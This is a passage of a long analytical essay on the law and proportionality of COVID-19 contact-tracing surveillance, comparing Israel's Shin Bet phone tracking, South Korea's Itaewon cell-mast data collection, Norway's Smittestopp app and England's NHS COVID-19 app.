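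The statute also helped the petitioners because Hayut read its words "suitable alternative" more broadly than the usual necessity test. Since using the Shin Bet on civilians was so unusual, she reasoned, ministers might sometimes have to accept a less effective alternative. Interviewers therefore did not have to find as many cases as phone tracking did to count as a suitable alternative.

The errors played a smaller part in the ruling than one might expect. Hayut accepted the state's argument that the duty to isolate came from other legislation, so she analysed the statute as an interference with privacy and not with liberty. The high rate of successful objections therefore counted mainly as evidence that the tool brought little benefit. For someone wrongly kept at home for days because of a patient two floors up, losing those days was presumably the main harm. Melcer came closer to this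 view, writing that the tool also indirectly harmed liberty and freedom of movement.

From 14 March the government could use the tool only for patients who did not cooperate with interviewers or reported no contacts. It also had to publish objective criteria covering both people who could not remember their contacts and those who refused to name them. The State Comptroller of Israel counted about 4,500 uncooperative patients among 720,000 cases between September 2020 and mid-April 2021, well under one per cent. The share of interviews that produced no contacts had fallen to about one per cent by then.

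The restriction made no exception for a surge. When new cases passed 3,000 a day, interviewers began to fall behind, and at the January peak they completed only 89 per cent of their investigations. The Shin Bet proposed using the tool for patients the interviewers had not reached, but under the ruling the government would have needed a new statute for that. Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, called the decision "a crime against the health of Israeli citizens", Reuters reported. The Court was taking less of a risk than it would have in the autumn, because infections were falling and vaccination was well advanced.

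### Automatic renewal

In its April 2020 ruling, the court relied on parliament to provide safeguards, and the following months gave critics plenty of evidence against that approach. Hostovsky Brandes argues in Verfassungsblog that the statute's safeguards were weak in practice because the government in effect renewed the power automatically. She says this supports earlier doubts about whether primary legislation protects anyone if it gives ministers vast emergency powers. The details support her argument. The Knesset committee could shorten or reject a declaration but not narrow whom it covered, and the sunset clause failed the first time it was needed. In December, according to The Jerusalem Post, a committee of ministers promised to limit the tool to uncooperative patients, but the government did not keep the promise.

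Still, having to legislate made a difference. In June 2020 the government gave up the tool for three weeks because it did not think a bill was worth the trouble while cases were low, and it had already dropped the police scheme in committee. The reports required by the statute gave the Knesset committee the data to discover that the ministry's success figures were inflated. The Supreme Court of Israel could also hold ministers to the statute's list of considerations. Under section 7(b)(6) alone, the judges could have asked little more than whether the danger was still severe and imminent, and in the winter of 2020–21 it probably was.

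However, this protection came slowly. Blanket tracking lasted nearly eight months, from 21 July 2020, when the statute took effect, until the restriction took effect on 14 March 2021. The lawsuit took more than five of those months. The ruling came too late to help anyone wrongly sent into home isolation in November because of the tool.

The judges could have struck the statute down, but Barak-Erez explained that they held back partly because of the election, since a barely functioning Knesset cannot easily write a replacement. The statute had been extended without a vote, and she added that its constitutionality would have been in much greater doubt if the Knesset had voted to extend it without seriously examining the alternatives.

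A better statute might have made much of the litigation unnecessary. The only number in the enacted law that restrained the tracking was the threshold of 200 new patients a day, which was so low that it hardly mattered during a wave. With the Shin Bet's own thresholds of 3,000 and 4,000, use of the tool would have been reduced whenever cases fell, without a petition or a hearing. In July 2020 legislators could not have known which thresholds to choose, but they could have required ministers to set and publish them before the first renewal. The Court ordered much the same thing after the twelfth declaration.

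## South Korea: tracing powers enacted before the pandemic

When South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, its government already had most of the legal powers it would use to trace patients. Parliament had added them to the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act after a 2015 outbreak of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. Korean officials could therefore cite an article written for epidemics, while Israel's ministers had to rely on a vague clause about national security. This made lawfulness easier to establish, but it did not show that any particular use of the powers was necessary or proportionate.

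### What changed after MERS

Ko, Park and Lim (2022) explain in *Data Governance and Trust* that Korean officials ordinarily need consent or a court warrant to collect location data or communications records. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against a prosecutor who had obtained the identities of everyone whose phone had connected to a single mobile phone mast. The general data protection statute contained an exemption for urgent public health needs, but parliament wanted a more concrete basis for contact tracing.

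During the MERS outbreak, the government at first kept the names of the hospitals treating patients secret. Epidemiologists wanted the names published to protect health workers, and the public wanted to know where patients had been. The government yielded to these demands and published the list on 5 June 2015. The same day, parliament received a bill requiring such publication in future, which it passed on 6 July. Ko and colleagues think this left too little time to consider privacy.

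Korea legislated years before COVID-19, but legislators were reacting to a recent mistake, when the government had kept too much information secret. The publication rule later led to too much being disclosed.

### What Article 76-2 lets officials demand

Article 76-2 of the amended Act covers confirmed patients and people whom officials suspect of being infected. During an outbreak, the national disease control agency and local governments can obtain these people's:

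- names and other identifying details
- medical and prescription records
- immigration records
- credit, debit and prepaid card transactions
- public transport card records
- CCTV footage
- phone location data

For location data, the article expressly overrides the consent rules in Korea's other laws, so nobody can opt out. The category of suspected people is broad. It includes anyone who has been close to a patient, has arrived from a high-risk region or may have been exposed to the pathogen in some other way. Officials can also order these people into quarantine.

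The article also requires recipients to use the data only for infectious disease work and to destroy it without delay when that work ends, according to *코로나19 팬데믹 동안의 방역정책과 헌법상 기본권의 충돌* (Kwon [권], 2025), a thesis on the pandemic and constitutional rights. The authorities must also notify the people concerned.

The Act lets the agency share the data with other government bodies, health insurers and medical professionals. Ko and colleagues write that in practice officials collected and shared much less than the Act allowed. The limit therefore came from the officials' restraint rather than from the statute.

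### The system that combined the data

On 26 March 2020, after a ten-day pilot, the government launched the Epidemic Investigation Support System. Engineers had adapted it from a data platform that several municipal governments had built for "smart city" projects. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a system may be more transparent and easier to audit than one developed for a security service.

An investigator needed approval from the police to request a patient's phone-mast data, and from an association of credit card companies to request payment data. The phone and card companies then sent the records to the investigator, who analysed them, interviewed the patient to check them and fill in gaps, and looked for links to other cases. Health authorities used the results to quarantine contacts and to disinfect or close premises.

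Ko and colleagues write that data were transferred in nearly real time after clearance, but they do not report how long a trace took before and after the system existed. The time saved probably came mostly from collecting records faster, since investigators still had to interview people.

The mast data gave the names and phone numbers of people who had been near a given mast. In central Seoul, masts stand 50 to 100 metres apart. The authorities could have worked out more exact positions by triangulation but did not. This made the records less revealing, but also made it harder to rule out people who had only been in the same street. Data minimisation conflicts with accuracy here, as it does in the design of tracing apps.

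The 2015 powers also had gaps. Before March 2020, officials used an app to monitor people in home quarantine by GPS, relying on each user's consent. People who refused faced manual monitoring or possibly being denied entry to the country, so it was doubtful whether users' consent was valid. On 4 March parliament amended the Act to authorise the tracking explicitly. The Ministry of Health and Welfare (2024) lists seven acts that amended it in 2020, though some may have made only minor changes.

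### Publishing patients' routes

Article 34-2, which parliament added after MERS, requires the authorities to publish patients' movements, the transport they used, the hospitals that treated them and the status of their contacts. Local governments posted the details online and sent alerts to phones nearby. The early notices omitted full names but gave a patient's age and sex, often an occupation or neighbourhood, and a detailed itinerary. Readers could sometimes identify the patient from these details, and Ko and colleagues report that some patients faced public ridicule. Restaurants and shops on the published routes abruptly lost customers.

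Local governments may not have had the power to publish these notices. A Korean study of proportionality, *코로나바이러스감염증-19 역학조사에 대한 비례 원칙의 고찰*, interprets the Act as reserving publication to the health minister. The version that Ko and colleagues describe, which includes amendments up to January 2021, gives local governments this duty too. If the study's interpretation of the earlier text is correct, many of the early notices failed the lawfulness condition, even though parliament had legislated on this subject.

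The amendment of 4 March 2020 was partly meant to define the scope and procedure of publication, according to its stated reasons in RISTEX's *感染症の予防及び管理に関する法律* (2021), a Japanese translation of the Act. Five days later, South Korea's National Human Rights Commission objected that the notices still revealed too much. It cited a survey in which people feared the stigma and loss of privacy that came with infection more than the disease. The commission warned that people might avoid testing, and recommended publishing places without linking them to an individual patient.

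This argument concerns suitability and necessity as well as privacy. A notice that discourages testing may hinder the search for infected people. Someone who ate at a restaurant needs to know that an infected person was there at the same time, but not that this person then went to a hotel.

The disease control agency responded with guidelines on 14 March. Local governments were to publish only the patient's movements from the day before symptoms began until isolation, include only places where infection was a realistic risk, and leave out home addresses and workplace names. In April the agency told them to delete each route 14 days after the patient's last contact with another person. But it also lengthened the published period by a day, starting it two days before symptoms began.

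### The Itaewon outbreak

During a holiday from 30 April to 5 May 2020, the virus spread among people visiting nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul popular with gay men. Investigators tried to telephone 4,961 people but reached only 2,032, or 41 per cent. Ko and colleagues attribute this mainly to handwritten visitor lists, on which some people had given false names or numbers because they feared their sexuality would become known.

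On 13 May the head of the disease control agency wrote to South Korea's three mobile carriers, asking for the names and phone numbers, by date, of everyone whose phone had connected to masts near the clubs for at least 30 minutes between 8 pm on 29 April and 8 am on 5 May. Jang (장, 2024) reports these terms in *코로나19 관련 이태원 기지국 접속자 정보수집에 관한 헌법재판소 2024. 4. 25. 선고*, a critical review of the later court ruling.

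Kwon cites a figure of 10,905 people from a news headline. But the headline appeared on 12 May, the day before the letter, and the letter is titled as a revised request. The figure therefore probably comes from an earlier request, and the final list may have been longer or shorter.

The 30-minute minimum excluded people just passing through, but it could not show whether someone had entered a club. A local resident, or someone having dinner two doors away, could easily have met it. The criterion was much looser than Israel's, which aimed to find people who had been within two metres of a patient.

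The agency passed the data to the Seoul city government, and officials texted people, urging them to get tested. Seoul had offered anonymous tests since 11 May, asking only for a phone number. The national government extended this to the whole country on 13 May, the day of the letter to the carriers, so it was offering anonymous tests while collecting the names of everyone who had been near the clubs.

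One strong argument for using the mast data is that investigators could not reach 2,929 people on their list. Anonymous testing helps only if people come forward, and a Bluetooth app would have had a similar weakness because it depends on infected people reporting their results. Parliament had voted in March to fine suspected patients who refused a test, but officials would still have had to find them first.

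Whether the mast data was necessary depends on how many infections it uncovered that anonymous testing would have missed. Kwon reports 277 infections in the outbreak. Ko and colleagues say that the less intrusive approach encouraged people to report and get tested, but they do not say how many infections either method found. The letter went out eight days after the period it covered, by which time some infected visitors had probably passed the virus on.

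The outbreak led the government to replace handwritten visitor lists at high-risk venues. From 10 June, visitors could show a QR code on their phones instead. The company that issued the code kept the visitor's identity, while a public body kept the venue, time and encrypted code. Officials combined the two only if a patient had visited the venue, and the system deleted the data after four weeks. These records are more accurate than phone-mast data because they show who entered the venue. Their drawback is that they cover visits by people who will never be near an outbreak.

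The government again reduced what the public notices disclosed. Under guidelines of 30 June, local governments were to list places instead of each patient's timeline, and to omit a place if investigators had found all the close contacts there. On 29 September parliament amended the Act to exclude from the notices sex, age and other information irrelevant to preventing disease. The implementing decree also excluded names and detailed addresses. In January 2021 a notice from Gwanak, a district of Seoul, gave only each patient's case number, likely source of infection and date of positive test.

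Ko and colleagues conclude that lists of places were enough for public health, which would mean the detailed itineraries were never necessary. However, they do not compare how many infections each kind of notice helped find.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

On 29 July 2020, a person whose details the agency had collected in Itaewon filed a constitutional complaint with the support of several activist groups. The complainant argued that connecting to a phone mast was no reason to suspect someone of being infected, that the statutory definition was too vague, and that singling out Itaewon could stigmatise a group. The complainant also relied on the 2018 ruling against the prosecutor.

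The Constitutional Court ruled unanimously on 25 April 2024. As Jang explains, it treated the collection of the data separately from the statute it was based on. The Court dismissed the complaint about the collection on procedural grounds. The agency had finished collecting the data and destroyed it before the complaint was filed, so the judges saw no remaining interest to protect.

The Court did uphold part of the statute on the merits. This was Article 76-2(1)1, which lets officials collect identifying details of people they suspect of being infected. In Kwon's account, the judges applied the steps of the proportionality test as follows:

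- **Aim:** preventing the spread of disease and protecting people's lives and health was legitimate.
- **Suitability:** collecting the information was an appropriate way to do so.
- **Necessity:** the authorities' measures were not excessive and kept the interference with rights to a minimum.
- **Balance:** the public interest in life and health could outweigh an individual's right to control personal data.

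Kwon also writes that the Court agreed to rule despite the deletion because the issue was important and could arise again. This may be true of the complaint about the statute, but it does not fit Jang's account of the complaint about the collection.

A case database at the Hungarian university ELTE reports that the Court found the government's measure constitutional. If Jang is right, this overstates the ruling, because the judges upheld a power to collect names and phone numbers without deciding whether the agency had used it lawfully in Itaewon.

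The hardest question was whether the Act allowed the agency to obtain people's locations. The agency had formally asked only for names and phone numbers, but the request covered people who had been near certain masts at certain times, so the list also revealed where each person had been. Jang reports that the judges acknowledged possible doubt on this point but considered it a question of how to apply the statute to particular facts, which did not urgently need a constitutional answer.

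Jang argues that the Court should have answered the question, since it has often ruled on interferences that had already ended but might recur or that raised important constitutional questions. In Jang's view, the decision lets a future government obtain names combined with locations through a one-page letter. This criticism seems fair, because mast requests are an obvious tool for the next outbreak and officials still do not know whether a request like the one in Itaewon is lawful.

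The Court's July 2022 ruling on criminal investigations shows what it might have examined. According to the Korean digital rights group Open Net (2022), the Court found fault with a law that let investigators obtain phone subscribers' details without a warrant, because the law did not require them to notify the subscribers. Article 76-2 does require notification, so it is stronger on that point, but notification does not resolve whether officials had good enough reason to put someone on the list.

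### A ruling almost four years later

The Court took 45 months to decide the case. Korean law gives it 180 days, but the Court treats this as guidance, and its average case took 809 days in 2023. It ruled almost a year after the government lowered its COVID-19 alert. Kwon argues that such delays deprive people of an effective remedy, and points out that ordinary courts had sometimes suspended pandemic measures while a case was pending.

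A faster ruling could have guided officials during the later waves of the pandemic, if the judges had been willing to rule on the data collection. It would not have prevented the agency from obtaining this complainant's details, which the agency had already destroyed before the case began.

The best reply to this criticism is that the Act's rules on use, notification and deletion limited officials from the first day, without anyone having to sue. In the Itaewon case, the agency destroyed its list within eleven weeks. Ko and colleagues add that the databases belong to a health agency with a narrow mandate, which makes them cumbersome for the government to use for surveillance. But the Act also lets the agency share data with other bodies, which weakens this safeguard.

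These rules do little to limit how many people officials may put on a list. Because the agency promptly deleted the data, as the deletion rule required, the complainant also lost the chance of a court ruling on whether the agency should have collected it.

The Human Rights Commission got results much faster. The agency issued its first guidelines on route notices five days after the commission objected, early in the epidemic. Parliament did not write the limits on personal details into the Act until September.

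## Norway and England: two contact-tracing apps

Unlike Israel and South Korea, which traced people without asking them, Norway and England asked people to install an app meant to warn them if they had been near an infected person. The two apps collected very different amounts of data. Norway's Smittestopp ("infection stop") sent every user's movements to a central database and ran for two months. The NHS COVID-19 app, which England shared with Wales, kept the record of contacts on people's phones and was still running a year after its launch.

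Whether a measure is necessary depends on the alternatives. When work on Smittestopp began in mid-March 2020, there were few good ways to trace contacts with Bluetooth alone. By June, Apple and Google had developed a system for doing so, and it was much harder to argue that Norway needed its central database.

### How the two designs find a contact

Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, sit side by side on a train for half an hour with the same tracing app on their phones. Anna's phone broadcasts a random number over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and changes the number every few minutes so that nobody can use it to follow her. Ben's phone records her numbers with the time and signal strength, and her phone records his. Neither phone stores a name or a place.

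Two days later Anna tests positive. Holzapfel, Karl and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Contact Tracing Service*, describe what happens next in a decentralised app:

1. A medical authority confirms the result, and Anna agrees to upload the numbers her own phone has broadcast over the past two or three weeks.
2. A server shuffles her numbers with those of other patients and makes them available to every user's phone.
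3. Ben's phone checks the server about once an hour and compares the patients' numbers with the ones it has recorded.
4. It finds Anna's numbers, estimates that the contact was long and close, and alerts Ben.

The authority never learns that Ben was on the train.

In a centralised app, Anna's phone uploads the numbers it has received from other phones, including Ben's. The server then works out who is at risk, as Scantamburlo, Dewitte and colleagues (2020) explain in *COVID-19 and Contact Tracing Apps*. The operator can link the numbers to users, so it can identify Ben, and over time it builds a record of whom each patient met.

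*Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App* (Bock, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) is a model assessment that a group of German scientists and data protection specialists wrote in April 2020, because no developer had yet published a complete one. It compares the designs and also describes a compromise in which patients can choose to donate their contact history for research. Smittestopp collected more data than any of the designs it compares.

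| Design | What leaves the phone | Where the matching happens | What the authority can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | A patient's own broadcast numbers, after a positive test | On other users' phones | Who the patients are, but not whom they met |
| Decentralised, with data donation | The same, plus contact histories that patients donate | On other users' phones | Who the patients are, and the contacts of those who donate |
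| Centralised | The numbers a patient's phone received, after a positive test | On a server | Who all the users are, and the patients' contacts |
| Smittestopp (April 2020) | Every user's location and contacts, whether or not anyone is ill | On a server | Every user's phone number, movements and contacts |

Even the decentralised design has weaknesses. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that someone could leave a phone and a video camera in a public place, check later which of the recorded numbers belonged to patients, and identify those patients in the footage. Signal strength is also a poor measure of distance, because it varies with the phone's chip, how the phone is held and what is between the two phones. Bock and colleagues warn that an app may register a contact through the wall between two flats. Much the same error occurred in Israel's phone tracking with neighbours on different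 floors.

### What Smittestopp collected

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched Smittestopp on 16 April 2020. Two months later, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, described the app in its notice of a temporary ban, *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (Datatilsynet, 2020). The app continuously recorded the phone's GPS position, altitude and speed, and any other users within Bluetooth range. About once an hour it uploaded the data to central storage, which kept them for 30 days. The institute counted someone as a close contact after 15 minutes within two metres, but it stored contacts up to about ten metres away in case the definition changed.

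The institute wanted to use the database to warn contacts by text message and to study how the population moved, to see whether restrictions were working. Users could not agree to only one of these uses. The app was voluntary, but its legal basis was a regulation. In the royal decree of 27 March, published by the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, the government explained that it doubted users' consent would meet the GDPR's strict requirements.

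The government consulted nobody outside government before issuing the regulation, although three weeks passed between the decree and the launch. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), a study of the app in the *Oslo Law Review*, criticises the regulation for having too few safeguards. Datatilsynet accepted the regulation as an emergency measure, but wrote that something so intrusive would normally need a statute.

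Combining the two purposes in one app probably harmed the tracing. An expert group appointed by the health ministry estimated that tracing would need well over half the population to have the app, while 10 per cent might be enough for studying movement. A combined app would collect movement data from more people than the research required, but it risked putting off those who were willing to share their contacts and not their location, and the institute badly needed those users for tracing.

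The alerts worked only in three test municipalities, Drammen, Trondheim and Tromsø. In an interim report, the expert group had advised keeping the app in testing. The institute nevertheless offered it to the whole country, so people in the other 353 municipalities supplied data that could not yet trigger an alert for anyone.

### Why the regulator moved to ban it

When Datatilsynet sent its notice on 12 June 2020, the app's target was 60 per cent of the population, but it had only 592,924 active users, just under 14 per cent of people aged 16 and over. Tracing works only if both people in an encounter have the app, so if users were spread evenly, it would cover only about 2 per cent of encounters between people in that age group (14 per cent of 14 per cent). The real share was probably somewhat higher, because friends and families tend to install the same apps, but it was still very low.

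There were also few infections to trace. The institute estimated that between 50 and 550 people in the whole country were infected, which would include about 6 to 61 app users if they were as likely to be infected as anyone else. In the test municipalities, the institute was able to compare contact tracing for 28 people. Several were already in quarantine and local tracers knew about others, so the institute saw no point in texting them.

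The movement research had produced even less. When the institute answered the regulator's questions on 1 June, it had no working system for anonymising and analysing the data. According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, the app had collected 9 billion GPS positions in three weeks, and nobody had used them. Datatilsynet stressed that an authority intrudes on people's privacy when it collects their data, whether or not it later analyses the data.

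On necessity, the regulator noted that manual tracing seemed to be working well and that a new emergency register already gave the institute daily figures on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. It also found that the institute had not shown why tracing needed GPS. At least 13 EU countries had developed apps that used only Bluetooth, which the regulator saw as a clear sign that Bluetooth was enough.

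That last inference is weak. In June 2020 nobody had shown that any of those apps prevented infections, and Norway's expert group had said it was still unknown how well tracing would work without central data. But the institute had to prove that GPS was strictly necessary, and it had not. It had also relied on the European Data Protection Board's statement that centralised apps could be acceptable. Datatilsynet replied that the Board meant apps that keep contacts on the phone until the user tests positive and agrees to upload them, which Smittestopp did not do.

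Users could not see what the app had stored about them, because the online service for this had not worked since the launch and the institute had no manual substitute. If users deleted their data, they also deleted the record of who had looked at it.

The regulator concluded that the app was not proportionate in the circumstances. The regulator's director, Bjørn Erik Thon, said that the app's legality "hinges on its public benefit", in a press release republished as the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020). The ban could be temporary, because the institute could document a greater benefit or change the design, and the regulator might change its view if infections rose sharply.

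### The argument about preparedness

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health stopped collecting data on 16 June, before the ban was final, and promised to delete what it had. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the assessment. In the institute's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), she said the decision would weaken preparedness because the institute was losing time to develop and test the app while the population had no immunity and no vaccine.

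She was right that the danger had not passed. Norway registered about 210,000 infections between the replacement app's launch in December 2020 and October 2021. The institute had also told the regulator that it was too early to judge the first app because so few people were ill. A regulator who considers only the current number of infections could prevent a country from ever having an app ready for the next wave, because such an app will always look useless between waves.

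But preparing for another wave did not require collecting the movements of nearly 600,000 people. Engineers can test whether an app detects 15 minutes of contact within two metres by giving phones to healthy volunteers and measuring where they stand. They need an epidemic only to test whether the app finds infected people whom interviewers miss. Stoltenberg herself asked users to keep the app installed so that the institute could reactivate it quickly, which would have preserved much of the preparedness without collecting any data.

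The institute also disputed the finding that it had no anonymisation system, according to the summary of its formal response in DataGuidance's *Norway* (2020). In mid-June it reported its first results from the app, which showed that people had begun standing closer together, with a noticeable change around 10 May. This is hard to reconcile with its letter of 1 June unless it finished the system in the following two weeks. Even so, the results were modest for the amount of data collected, and they did not require every user's location history.

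### The replacement app

Norway launched a second app, also called Smittestopp, on 21 December 2020. It used code from the Danish app and the Apple and Google system, recorded no locations and kept contacts on the phone. The institute invited outside critics to help develop the app. By October 2021 people had downloaded it about a million times, but only 5,664 had used it to send a warning, fewer than 3 per cent of those who had tested positive since its launch.

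*COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* calls the new app harmless but probably useless, and argues that its designers took data minimisation further than the law required. Norwegian law already requires infected people to help tracers find their contacts. Iceland's app let patients send their recorded contacts to the tracing team, and Norway could have legislated for a similar app. But after the first app, the public might not have trusted one that shared any personal data.

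Other problems had little to do with privacy. Users needed confirmation from the national disease register before sending a warning, and test results reached the register late, so manual tracers could reach known contacts sooner. Until late March 2021 the app was available only in Norwegian and English, although the epidemic had hit people born abroad much harder.

The legal basis had also changed, from a regulation to consent. The *Oslo Law Review* study makes a good case that this avoided a public debate, even though consent may look more respectful of users. Users can only accept or refuse an app, while legislators can influence what it collects and how long it runs.

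### England's change of design

England also began with a centralised app, which it tried out on the Isle of Wight during the first phase of the national NHS Test and Trace programme. An evaluation found that the island's epidemic eased markedly. However, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) notes that there was no data to separate the app's effect from that of the rest of the programme. The government abandoned this version, so the trial never showed whether a central record of contacts was worth having.

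The replacement, built on the Apple and Google system, launched across England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Users entered the first half of their postcode, and the app did not track their location. The UK's data protection regulator, Apple and Google all approved its design, including what data it collected. Apple and Google thus had a say in how much a public health authority could learn about an epidemic, though voters could not hold them to account.

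The government had not made a compelling case for storing data centrally, and it now had an alternative that collected much less data. It still had to find out whether the alternative worked.

### How many infections the app prevented

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of the app's first three months. About 16.5 million people used the app regularly, 28 per cent of the population. Around 560,000 of them tested positive, and 72 per cent of these agreed to warn their contacts. The app sent about 1.7 million alerts, roughly four for each user who agreed, while manual tracers reached 1.8 contacts per patient.

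About 6 per cent of the people alerted by England's app later reported a positive test, compared with 3.5 to 4.6 per cent for Israel's phone tracking. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two countries had different infection rates and testing rules. Until spring 2021, a warning from a tracer or the app did not entitle people in England without symptoms to a free laboratory test. Still, the figures do not suggest that Israel's more intrusive system was better at identifying infected people.

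Wymant and colleagues estimated the infections prevented in two ways. In one, they used a model to multiply the number of alerts by the chance that an alerted person was infected, then adjusted for how early the alert arrived, how well people isolated and how many others they would otherwise have infected. How well people isolated was the hardest part to estimate. In one set of surveys only 11 per cent of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in others adherence was above 80 per cent. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61 per cent of transmission.

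The other method compared neighbouring local authorities with different levels of app use. App use was higher in rural and richer areas, where people may have been more careful anyway, so differences in case numbers might not have been due to the app. Areas where many people later installed the app already had different case numbers before its launch. The researchers therefore compared only neighbours with similar case numbers before the launch, which removed this earlier association.

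Kendall and colleagues later extended the model to the app's whole first year. They could not repeat the comparison of areas, because people were travelling more and because vaccination and past infection had made areas differ in new ways.

| Study and method | Period | Cases prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wymant and colleagues, model | October to December 2020 | 284,000 (108,000 to 450,000) | 4,200 (1,600 to 6,600) |
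| Wymant and colleagues, comparison of areas | October to December 2020 | 594,000 (317,000 to 914,000) | 8,700 (4,700 to 13,500) |
| Kendall and colleagues, model | September 2020 to September 2021 | 1 million (450,000 to 1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600 to 13,000) |

England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases and 32,500 deaths in the first three months, so even the lowest estimate is substantial. The ranges for the comparison of areas are statistical confidence intervals, while those for the two models show how the result changes under different assumptions. If the true figures for isolation or timing lie outside the values the researchers tried, the true effect could also lie outside the models' ranges.

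The two estimates for 2020 may differ for at least two reasons. The comparison of areas may still credit the app with the effects of careful people's behaviour, which would make its estimate too high. Or the app may have led users to keep their distance to avoid an alert, an effect the model leaves out. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure was probably between the two estimates.

Some of the best evidence that the effect was real comes from a change on 29 October 2020, when the developers lowered the risk threshold for sending an alert. Alerts per patient rose 2.9 times, and the estimated effect rose 2.4 to 2.8 times. In the model, part of this increase is automatic because the number of alerts is an input. The comparison of areas does not use that number and also showed a larger effect after the change, although a lockdown and a new variant arrived in the same weeks.

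The researchers were not entirely independent. Both papers list Zühlke Engineering, a software company, as an author affiliation, and the 2023 paper also lists the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over the app. These ties don't justify dismissing the results, but an evaluation by people with no connection to the app would have been more persuasive.

### When the balance changed

The app sent about 7 million alerts over the year, or about 730 for each death prevented on Kendall and colleagues' central estimate (about 540 to 1,520 across their range). Most of the people alerted never reported a positive test, and many would have stayed at home unnecessarily.

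The average covers a year in which the benefit of preventing a case fell sharply. Kendall and colleagues used a death rate of 1.9 per cent of cases for the Alpha wave in the winter and 0.2 per cent for the Delta wave in the summer of 2021, so preventing a case in July saved roughly a tenth as many lives as in January. They also assumed that people followed the advice less closely by then. Those who did follow it made much the same sacrifice as in the winter for a much smaller benefit, yet the app sent so many alerts in June and July that newspapers called it a "pingdemic".

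By then there was also a better alternative to isolation, because from 16 August the app advised fully vaccinated users to take a test instead. Users could also switch tracing off, and the number with it on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in September.

The choice to install the app was not always completely free, though. When some venues had to start recording visitors' details, the app made checking in convenient, and the number of users rose to 18 million. Bock and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a voluntary app could become a condition of entering buildings. England did not go that far, but the check-in rule gave people a reason to install the app even if they did not want alerts.

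Others had little choice because they could not easily use an app. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news account of the findings, digitally excluded people had difficulty with the apps, and too little financial and practical support made it harder for people to isolate. An alert cannot prevent many infections if the person who receives it cannot afford to stay at home.

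### What epidemiologists lost

The privacy-preserving design left researchers with "very little data to work with" (Kendall, 2021, *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*). They could count alerts and positive tests, but they could not follow chains of infection, tell how many people were warned by both the app and a human tracer, or link positive results that the same person entered on different days. To estimate deaths, they had to apply national death rates and assume that app users and the people they would have infected resembled everyone else.

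Researchers might also have used central records to learn how the risk of infection varies with time and distance, or whether a few patients cause most of the spread. The records could also have given a better estimate of how many infections England's app prevented, which is known only to within several hundred thousand cases. Collecting so little data made the app easier to justify, but it also made it harder to prove the benefit that a government needs to justify collecting the data.

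Researchers could get this information without a database of the whole population. Under Bock and colleagues' compromise, patients could donate their contact histories, and a few thousand donors might be enough to study how the virus spreads at different distances. The donors would not be typical of the population, so the results would need correcting. Norway's expert group also suggested that each phone combine its location and contact data and add statistical noise before uploading the result. The group believed this would not reduce the quality of the data. Norway did have central data, which English researchers lacked, but learned very little from it before deleting it.

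### Test and Trace without an impact assessment

The NHS COVID-19 app had its own published impact assessment, linked from its privacy notice (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). The much larger Test and Trace programme had none when it began on 28 May 2020. It collected patients' names, dates of birth and contact details, and information about the people they had met. European data protection law, which still applied in the UK, required an assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people.

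The Independent reported that the health department admitted the omission only after a campaign group, Open Rights Group, threatened to sue. In its own account, *Government admits Test and Trace unlawful*, the group said the programme had therefore been unlawful since its first day. The government replied that this did not mean anyone had misused the data, Verdict reported. Both claims can be true, because contacting a patient's family may be entirely justified even if nobody has completed the required analysis. Without the analysis, though, it is harder to know which parts of the programme are justified.

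For example, the department had planned to keep the data for 20 years. According to the group's lawyer, it could not explain why when challenged and agreed to eight years. The department should have considered that question in an impact assessment before the programme started, without needing a threat of legal action.

Completing an assessment is not enough either, as Norway's case shows. The institute finished its assessment of Smittestopp on 13 April, three days before the launch, when it was too late to change the design. The *Oslo Law Review* study found that the institute discussed no alternatives in the assessment, and that it acknowledged there was no way yet to anonymise the data but did not consider whether there ever would be. The institute simply asserted that the benefit to society outweighed the right to private life.

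### What a trial with stopping rules would have needed

Each app's lawfulness depended on how many infections it would prevent, which neither government could have known before launch. Under the precautionary approach, a state may introduce a measure without proof that it works if it keeps the measure under review. A time-limited trial would have set a deadline for that review.

Norway's expert group had already described much of the first stage. The institute should have kept the app in the test municipalities, with volunteers who knew they were helping to develop it, until the tracing worked. It should also have waited to collect data for each purpose until it had a system that could use the data. Waiting would have been enough to avoid collecting the 9 billion GPS positions that went unused.

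A trial also needs something to compare the results with. Wymant and colleagues called the lack of a randomised or systematic experiment the main limitation of their study. England could have launched the app in randomly chosen areas a few weeks before the others. The areas that waited would have gone without a possible benefit, but in hindsight the loss from a staggered start in October would have been relatively small, because most of the prevented cases came in November and December. England could have withheld less by giving everyone the app at once and lowering the alert threshold first in randomly chosen areas. Comparing those areas with the rest would have shown whether more alerts led to fewer infections.

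The government would then have had to publish its criteria before seeing the results. Smittestopp had a target of 60 per cent of the population, but the institute's risk analysis set no minimum uptake for the app to be useful in monitoring the population. Israel's ministers made the same mistake when they kept renewing phone tracking without saying what would end it. Norway could have given the app eight weeks to find, say, 50 infected contacts whom interviewers had missed, and required it to have a working service for people who wanted to see their data. If the app had not met these requirements, collection would have stopped automatically, and a body other than the institute would have decided whether it could resume.

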